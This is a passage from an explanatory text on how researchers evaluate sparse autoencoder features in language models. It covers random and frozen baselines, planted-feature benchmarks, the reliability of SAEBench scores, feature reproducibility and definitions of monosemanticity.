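A score doesn't help researchers choose between features if bad ones score as well as good ones. To check, researchers score features that ought to fail, such as those extracted from a network with random weights. They also use artificial data whose true features they know, and they retrain dictionaries to see whether they get the same features again.

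### Random networks

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and then trained an SAE on the randomized model. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

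Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the original and random versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The test could still give low scores, because they fell nearly to chance when the researchers fed the trained model a fresh random vector in place of every token.

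Features from a random network can score well because the network still receives real text. Every occurrence of "stop" enters the network as the same vector, and multiplying that vector by a random matrix gives another fixed vector. More generally, suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same strengths. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but random layers seemed to preserve this sparse structure or even add to it in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues.

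An SAE can therefore find a feature for "stop" in a random network, and the description "the word 'stop'" will predict very well when that feature fires. The high score is correct, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything.

Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of network by how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total strength that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

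H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

which is 0 for a feature that fires only on "stop" and 3 for one whose strength is divided equally among eight tokens. In trained models the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy isn't a sign of quality in itself, because the features from the model that received random vectors had high entropy too.

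The 2023 and 2025 results are compatible. Bricken and colleagues also found single-token features in their random model, but a person can discount these as trivial, while the fuzzing test doesn't lower their scores for that. Model size also matters. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues' model had only one layer.

A test of causal effect would separate a trained network's features from a random network's more sharply. A random network's predictions are nonsense with or without a given feature, so none of its features can cause appropriate behaviour.

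### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and crippled the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the features' directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions.
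- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

If the scores measure what an SAE has learned, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher than the baselines. The paper's abstract instead reports similar scores: 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). But the baseline scores come from different baselines, with 0.69 from the frozen decoder and 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the reconstruction captures.

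| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder in this table contains some information about the model, because the researchers drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activity.

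Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5 on probing but only a quarter of it on causal editing, so the causal test distinguishes the two. At a later layer of the same model, it could not have done so, because even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, little better than an edit that changed nothing. The baselines there scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

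Korznikov and colleagues also tested for statistical significance, using three random seeds for each SAE. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are equally good.

### Is the soft-frozen decoder a fair baseline?

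The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on causal editing, but it has more freedom than its name suggests. At the limit of what the rule allows, a direction d is

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training chooses u. A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that the model uses. If all 73,728 directions in this SAE were purely random, the one closest to a given target would typically have a similarity of just under 0.1.

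Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by showing that the probability that an arbitrary true feature has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out the baseline learning a feature's exact direction, but its directions could still turn a long way towards the feature.

They also tried tighter limits. The table below compares these with the completely frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. In every case, the starting directions were drawn evenly from all possible directions.

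| Minimum similarity to starting direction | Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | Any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The causal editing score changes most between the first two rows, where a turn of at most 18 degrees brings three quarters of the improvement from full training. Small turns therefore seem to account for much of what the SAE learns. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall as the limit tightens, but the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one, so its good score on causal editing doesn't show that the test is easy to pass by chance.

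The completely frozen decoder has a different weakness as a baseline. Its encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features fire. David Chanin showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* with two broken copies of a public SAE. One had random weights, with a threshold set so that about as many features fired as in the original. In the other, he shuffled the directions among the features, so each one fired at the right time but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

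| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

(The sae-probes score is a version of sparse probing that SAEBench added later. It uses 113 classification tasks where the original used 5.)

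The random copy did worse on all six scores, so each score can distinguish this trained SAE from a completely random one. Without this comparison, the random copy's probing scores of about 0.74 could be mistaken for those of a mediocre SAE. The shuffled copy did as well as the original on the first three scores, although its reconstructions would be useless.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines for those three scores, because the inputs that excite each of its features are random. It scored within 0.09 of full training on probing but did much worse on interpretability, where roughly 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while fully trained features averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. The results support that criticism much more strongly for probing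 than for causal editing.

### Planted features

On artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built their data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct number of active ones, then looked for SAE features that closely matched those directions.

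In the more realistic version, some planted features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the planted features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number.

Differences in how often features fire help explain the gap between 71% and 9%. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can explain a lot of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest.

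The result is more damaging in the version where all planted features were equally common, because no small group of features dominates. The same three designs still explained about two thirds of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The task was possible, since TopK found 99.9%, but the variance explained did not reveal that the other designs had failed.

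Features interfere heavily with each other in this test. When 20 features of similar strength are active in 100 dimensions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about √(20/100), or 45% of that feature's strength. The same estimate gives 21% for the benchmark *SynthSAEBench*, which has about 34 active features in 768 dimensions.

That benchmark's planted features are also more like real concepts. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent never fire together. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 features, because a language model probably also has more features than the SAEs trained on it.

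The best SAE design, Matryoshka, recovered the planted features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.97. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions made these SAEs explain more of the variance but recover the features less well.

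Rankings on planted data also differ between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark with their own training settings, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. In the benchmark's own experiments, which did not include TopK, Matryoshka came first among five designs. The two groups measured recovery slightly differently, but the training settings probably matter as much as the choice of design.

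All this data consists of linear directions, which is what SAEs assume about real networks. An SAE that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model. Even an SAE that succeeds might fail on a language model that represents some concepts in another way.

### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin, who also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, audited six of SAEBench's scores in three ways. He first measured noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 s. Because he estimated s from only five runs, a difference must exceed 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s, to be reliable at the usual 95% level.

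| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. On sparse probing, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.029 lower than the fully trained SAE. That gap is below the smallest reliable difference for sparse probing, so a single run of each SAE could not have shown which was better.

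Next, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction improved, but TPP and SCR both fell for all four SAEs when computed with 50 or more features. SCR also fell for two of the SAEs with its standard ten features. By these scores, stopping training early would have given better SAEs. This could in principle be right, since training might improve reconstruction while making the features worse.

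The planted features make that explanation less likely. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's data and measured how closely their directions matched the planted ones. He then built artificial versions of three scores and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in the same order as this measure did. The table gives the rank correlations. A good score should have a high positive correlation however many features it uses.

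| Score | Few features | More features | Most features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR seems to work fairly well with ten features. But Chanin built a perfect SAE from the planted features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he changed how often the planted features fired or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. With 500 features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to compare SAEs.

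Sparse probing did much better, though its scores can hit a ceiling. With 16 features, nearly every SAE detected single planted features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs differed considerably in how well their directions matched the planted ones.

He could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because planted features have no meaning that anyone could put into words. Automated interpretability, the most common way of judging features, has therefore not had this test, and its low noise shows only that repeated measurements agree.

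Researchers often compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four such variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores varied clearly more between variants than one would expect by chance. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, two are versions of sae-probes and one is RAVEL's final score. On several other scores, including SCR with ten features, a different variant scored best for each of the three starts. The rankings produced by different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs and only 0.08 for the similar ones.

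Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable score and attributes this to its larger set of tasks and more careful probe training. The score can't detect shuffled directions, so a researcher who wants to use features for steering would also need a causal score. RAVEL's final score is a reasonable choice, since it had little noise and fell sharply for both broken SAEs.

### Do the same features come back?

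Bricken and colleagues' fifth claim was that a similar feature appears in a different model. Each of their four features had a close match in a second language model, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. This is strong evidence that the Arabic feature is not an accident of one training run, but the researchers had picked easy concepts.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared whole dictionaries. Their test should have been easier to pass, because they used the same language model and the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both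 cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

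SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total strength, like those Bricken and colleagues used, had more features in common than TopK SAEs did. Smaller dictionaries and longer training also increased the overlap. The SAE design and the choice of concepts both help explain why the four features from 2023 recurred so well.

A feature without a counterpart in the other SAE can still be good. One such feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fires on fragments of words and has almost nothing in common with it. The second SAE seems to have missed an understandable feature. On average, though, features found in more SAEs had higher interpretability scores.

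Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one of them, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar direction. If 76 did, the feature's recurrence rate was 76/95, or 80%. The average rate was about 75%, but most features had rates near 0% or 100%. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if its rate was at most 5%.

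Unstable features tended to fire on superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing stable features also did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. This held even though the researchers removed four unstable features for each stable one, to compensate for stable features firing about 2.4 times as often.

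This doesn't mean that unstable features are noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupy much the same region of the space, even though the individual directions differ. An example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has features along the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

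These are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But the cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is never above 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs would have no features in common. This would show that these particular directions are arbitrary, while the space they span is a real property of the model's activity.

Recurrence also depends on how often a feature fires. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired least often also recurred least. A researcher who kept only recurring features would therefore tend to discard features for rare topics.

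More training data makes features more reproducible, even where it hardly changes the usual scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of activity from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They defined a shared feature the same way Paulo and Belrose did.

| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE: BatchTopK | ReLU |
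| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to their final values at the small data budgets, and automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher than with the full data. An SAE can therefore get nearly the same scores with mostly different features. Keeping examples that differed as much as possible from one another gave higher interpretability scores than keeping random ones in 79% of comparisons, but generally made reconstruction worse.

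The percentages in the table may overstate how reproducible the features are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. With different starting weights, the overlap could be lower.

A feature that recurs reliably across training runs can still be misleading. Recurrence is good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of the starting weights, but it can't rule out an error that the method produces every time. The feature for words beginning with S misses "short" because leaving that word out lowers the sparsity penalty, and the penalty is the same in every run. The single-token features of a random network would probably recur too, since they come from the text.

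## What it means for a feature to have one meaning

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it has a single meaning, but they don't agree on how to judge some cases. For example, one of the features that Chanin and colleagues studied fires on words beginning with S, but not on "short", which another feature covers. "Begins with S, except for words that another feature covers" describes the feature better than "begins with S", but sounds less like a single meaning.

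### Five definitions

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, finds five criteria in current use. Researchers may call a feature or neuron monosemantic because:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- a short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation
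- nobody can split it into smaller components

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the S feature fires on a coherent set of inputs but doesn't reliably detect its concept.

The paper argues that much of the disagreement comes from treating all five criteria as definitions, when only two conditions define single meaning. The feature must correspond to a single variable that has a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail, or grain. Other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of single meaning or identify properties that make a feature easier for people to understand.

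Two examples from earlier sections support this division. The top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT were coherent within each collection of texts but had a different theme in each, so coherent inputs are only evidence of a single meaning. One of Bricken and colleagues' base64 features seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings. It presumably had the same meaning before anyone could describe it, so a short description helps people understand a feature but isn't required for the feature to have one meaning.

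The causal condition is hard to apply because it requires knowing which variables a model computes, which is what a decomposition is supposed to reveal. In practice, researchers have to guess a variable and test the guess by intervening on the feature, so the test has the same problems as any other intervention.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a feature fires equally on capital and lowercase L. If the model has to name a word's first letter, the answer is the same for "Lion" and "lion", so splitting the feature would add nothing to the explanation. If the model has to copy the word exactly, it also needs the letter's case. We could then split the feature in two, or keep it whole and add a general feature for capital letters. For the whole alphabet, the first option takes 52 features and the second takes 27. Which is right depends on how the model stores the information, so even in this simple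 example we can't count the feature's meanings just by looking at the inputs it fires on.

In the first layers, before the model has used the context, a feature that fires on "bank" in both the river and the money sense may represent only which word is present. That is a single variable, and later layers could use it to work out the sense. In a late layer, the same firing pattern would more strongly suggest two meanings, especially if the feature promoted both "loan" and "fishing" wherever it fired.

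*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) proposes evaluations based on words with several senses, because it isn't obvious that a learned feature can distinguish them. If such a test rewards only features that separate the senses, it will penalise a feature that represents a word regardless of its sense, even in a layer where the model's computation requires such a feature.

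One could also ablate the "bank" feature in both kinds of text and compare the effects, but different effects wouldn't prove that it has two meanings. A feature's effect can vary with the prompt, as with Hoang and colleagues' copying features, so a feature can have a single causal role without having the same effect on the output every time.

The third case is a feature for every script other than the Latin alphabet. It has a short description, but Arabic, Korean and Cyrillic have little in common except that they aren't Latin. If the feature only makes English words less likely, it has the same effect in every script, and "not English" is one variable. If it makes Arabic, Korean and Cyrillic characters all more likely, the model needs other information to choose between them, and separate features would explain the model's predictions better.

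The neuron that best matched Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature can reasonably be described as firing on non-English text. That description is a poor summary of what the neuron does, though, because the neuron barely affects Arabic tokens.

All three features can be described in a few words, so description length doesn't help much in deciding these cases. Length also depends on which words a language happens to have. English uses "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river, and "non-English" covers dozens of scripts.

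### The problem of grain

A finer set of features can always predict a model's behaviour at least as well as a coarser one, given enough data, because one can ignore any distinction that doesn't help. If any improvement in prediction, however small, showed that a feature had several meanings, almost no feature would have one meaning until each stood for a single state of the layer. A feature should therefore count as having several meanings only if splitting it improves prediction enough to justify the extra features. How much is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

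This would matter less if networks had a natural set of smallest units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs find such a set. In the paper, a set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller parts).

One test of completeness is to add features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE now includes it twice. Features whose directions were unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. In an SAE with 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure".

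Larger dictionaries therefore add new features as well as finer versions of old ones. Some features in the larger dictionaries also resembled several features in the smaller ones at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", which is more specific than "blue" but not more basic. The sparsity penalty favours these combined features because the SAE then needs only one active feature per object instead of two.

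To see whether real features were combinations like this, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 features from a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

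The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. But the result is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries aren't atomic.

The fact that a feature can be split is only weak evidence that it has several meanings. An Einstein feature can be split into scientist, famous and German, but all three apply whenever it fires. When Bricken and colleagues' four-topic neuron fires, usually only one of its topics applies, and a researcher doesn't know which, so the neuron is ambiguous and the Einstein feature is not. A definition of single meaning that requires a feature to be indivisible would exclude both, even though they can be split for very different reasons.

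Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Some concepts may also need a unit larger than one feature. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that combinations of features matched meanings much better than the best single features in all three models tested. So a claim that a feature has one meaning is incomplete unless it specifies how finely meanings are distinguished and which behaviour the feature is supposed to explain.

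### Three attempts at a number

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, scored neurons in small networks whose inputs contained 512 known features. (These were properties of the made-up data, so they are concepts in the sense used here.) They presented each concept alone at strength 1 and calculated

r = (strongest response) / (sum of all positive responses)

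A neuron that responds to four concepts with strengths of 6, 2, 1 and 1 scores 6/10, or 0.6. One that responds equally to k concepts scores 1/k, which is 0.25 for four concepts.

Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999. They call the threshold arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1, so a slightly different threshold would probably have given similar counts. They found that networks could do their task equally well, as measured by loss, with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

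The ratio requires a complete list of concepts, which nobody has for a language model. It also depends on how finely the list divides those concepts. A neuron that responds equally to capital and lowercase L scores 1 if the list has one entry for L and 0.5 if it has two.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start from texts that people have labelled as containing a concept or not. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score is

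score = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

Here a₀ is how accurately the best single feature separates the two groups of texts. The local term is 2 × (a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the next-best feature after the best one is removed. The global term is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from letting a classifier use more features. A score of 1 means that one feature detects the concept perfectly and every other feature is useless for detecting it.

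The first row below is Härle and colleagues' example from a Llama 3 SAE, and the others are invented.

| Case | a₀ | a₁ | Local | Global | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real SAE | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| One perfect Arabic feature | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical, perfect Arabic features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A feature for Arabic and HTTP requests, tested on texts with no HTTP requests | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

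(The rounded figures in the first row give 0.33, but Härle and colleagues report 0.34.)

The last two rows show that this score mainly measures whether a concept has only one feature, not whether a feature has only one meaning. Both Arabic features in the third row have exactly one meaning, but the duplication halves the score. The feature in the last row has two unrelated meanings but scores perfectly because the test covers only one of them. The score is still useful for finding or editing a concept in one place. Härle and colleagues also trained SAEs that reserve a particular feature for each labelled concept. These scored much higher, as expected, because they were trained for what the score measures.

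Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare how strongly a feature or neuron fires on different concepts. Their score measures how little its distributions of strength overlap. For k concepts,

D = √( [H(M) − average H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

where fᵢ is the distribution of strengths on concept i, M is the average of those distributions, and H is the entropy. D is 0 if the feature fires in the same way on every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Suppose a feature can only fire at a strength of 2 or 5, and the two concepts are sport and business:

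| On sport | On business | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 5 | Always 2 | 1 |
| 5 on 80% of texts, 2 on the rest | 2 on 80% of texts, 5 on the rest | 0.53 |
| 5 on half, 2 on half | 5 on half, 2 on half | 0 |

The feature in the top row fires on both concepts and still gets a perfect score. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and think a unit that responds to several concepts at clearly different strengths may count as monosemantic. Such a unit would not be monosemantic under most of the five definitions, and someone who knew only that the feature was firing couldn't tell which concept was present.

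Setting a feature that represents two concepts to zero removes both. Fereidouni and colleagues instead weakened each feature according to the probability that its current strength came from the concept they wanted to remove. This worked better on SAE features than on the model's own activity in 38 of 40 comparisons, whereas full removal did so in only 19 of 40.

On news stories in four categories, the average D in Gemma 2 2B was 0.37 for the model's own activity, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on the other four datasets. But part of the improvement may come from a rule that gives D = 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. A feature that fires on only one text therefore gets D = 1, and larger SAEs have many rare features. The test also can't detect a second meaning, such as cookery, that falls outside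 the chosen categories.

All three scores need a list of concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model for comparing inputs. Someone still has to decide how alike two inputs must be to share a meaning.

### Descriptions that list several meanings

The most common substitute for a direct measure is the automated interpretability score. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for example, measures monosemanticity with such a score and takes a high value to mean that a feature represents "a single, coherent concept".

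Zhang and Wang object that the score doesn't measure how many concepts a feature responds to. If a feature fires on five unrelated things and its description lists all five, a language model can predict very well from the description when the feature fires, so the feature gets the same score as one with a single meaning and an equally good description. They add that frequently firing features are especially likely to benefit, because the model writing the description is given more examples and can include more of the meanings. They consider claims of monosemanticity based only on these scores unsupported.

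The argument is right that a high score can't rule out several meanings. In practice, though, a feature with several meanings may still score lower, because the description often misses some of them, as happened with the neuron that fired on days of the week and on a sentence about Philadelphia. A low score can therefore reveal meanings the description missed.

Zhang and Wang's remedy, a limit of 15 words per description, helps only with long lists. The nine-word description "Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" covers all four topics of Bricken and colleagues' neuron. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score on their ranking test doesn't show how many concepts a feature represents either. A stricter check would split the description into its parts and test whether any one part predicts the firing as well as the whole description does. No single part would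 do so for the four-topic neuron.

### Testing the scores themselves

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, looked for a way to check scores of single meaning without knowing a model's true concepts. They begin with artificial data where the concepts are known directions, and define the polysemanticity of a dictionary as

P = average over features of (1 − c²)

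where c is the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest concept. P is 0 if every feature points along one concept. If the concepts are at right angles, a feature that mixes k of them equally contributes 1 − 1/k, or 0.5 for two concepts and 0.8 for five.

An SAE can reduce its error by mixing concepts. Suppose three concepts are each present on 10% of tokens, but the dictionary has room for only two features. If each feature represents one concept, the SAE leaves out the third and makes an error on 10% of tokens. Now suppose two of the concepts occur together on 6% of tokens, and each occurs without the other on 4%. If one feature merges these two and the other represents the third concept, the SAE makes an error only when one of the merged concepts occurs without the other, which is 8% of tokens. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixed features are often the best response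 to the training data and not a failure of training.

They also prove that if an SAE is allowed fewer active features or less reconstruction error, the lowest polysemanticity it can reach stays the same or rises. They reason that any good measure of polysemanticity should show this pattern in real SAEs. To check whether each score does, they compared pairs in which one SAE had no more active features and no more error than the other, and was lower on at least one of the two. By their reasoning, that SAE should be more polysemantic. They counted how often each score gave the opposite result, and also calculated a rank correlation over the whole set of SAEs.

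They tested nine scores from SAEBench on TopK SAEs for Gemma:

| Score | Pairs in the wrong order | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect measure | 0% | Close to +1 |
| Sparse probing | 35% | +0.19 |
| Feature splitting | 44% | +0.21 |
| A random score | 50% | 0 |
| Unlearning | 76% | −0.54 |
| Automated interpretability | 89% | −0.68 |

TPP, absorption and a score for isolating attributes were close to random. On ReLU SAEs, every score except feature splitting moved in the wrong direction. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly passes, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive one, is the furthest from passing.

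This result is less damaging to the scores than it looks. The theorem is about the best SAE that each budget allows, and trained SAEs may not be the best. Among well-trained SAEs of one size, using fewer active features usually means more error, so few pairs would qualify for the comparison. Many of the pairs that do qualify probably differ in dictionary size or quality of training. A larger dictionary can have both fewer active features and less error because it has more features to choose from, and it may well have less mixing too. If it does, the test would count a score as wrong for correctly rating it as less mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally improve as dictionaries grow, which could explain much of automated interpretability's poor result on this test.

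Mencattini and colleagues point out that passing the test wouldn't prove that a score measures polysemanticity either. They suggest building future measures on text whose concepts researchers control. Researchers would then have a list of the concepts, which they don't have for language models, but they would still have to decide, for example, whether capital and lowercase L count as one concept or two.

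## Must a feature have one meaning to be useful?

Even without an agreed way to count a feature's meanings, one can ask whether the count matters. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. People can understand a large model only by breaking it into parts that they can understand one at a time.
2. Nobody can understand a part with several meanings by itself.
3. Explaining a model, monitoring it and changing it safely all depend on understanding its parts.

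If all three are true, each of these uses needs features with a single meaning.

### Understanding parts one at a time

Bricken and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out how fast the number of possible states grows with the size of a network. If each of the 512 neurons in their layer could only be high or low, the layer would have 2⁵¹² states, or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many for anyone to examine. If the layer divides into 4,096 features that can each be understood separately, 4,096 descriptions might be enough.

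Some researchers hoped to check a model's safety by searching a list of its features for anything dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety. This would work best if the strong feature hypothesis were true. According to this hypothesis, a network represents everything it uses as directions in its activity, and each direction stands for something a person could recognise without knowing about the rest of the network. A long enough list of features would then describe the model completely.

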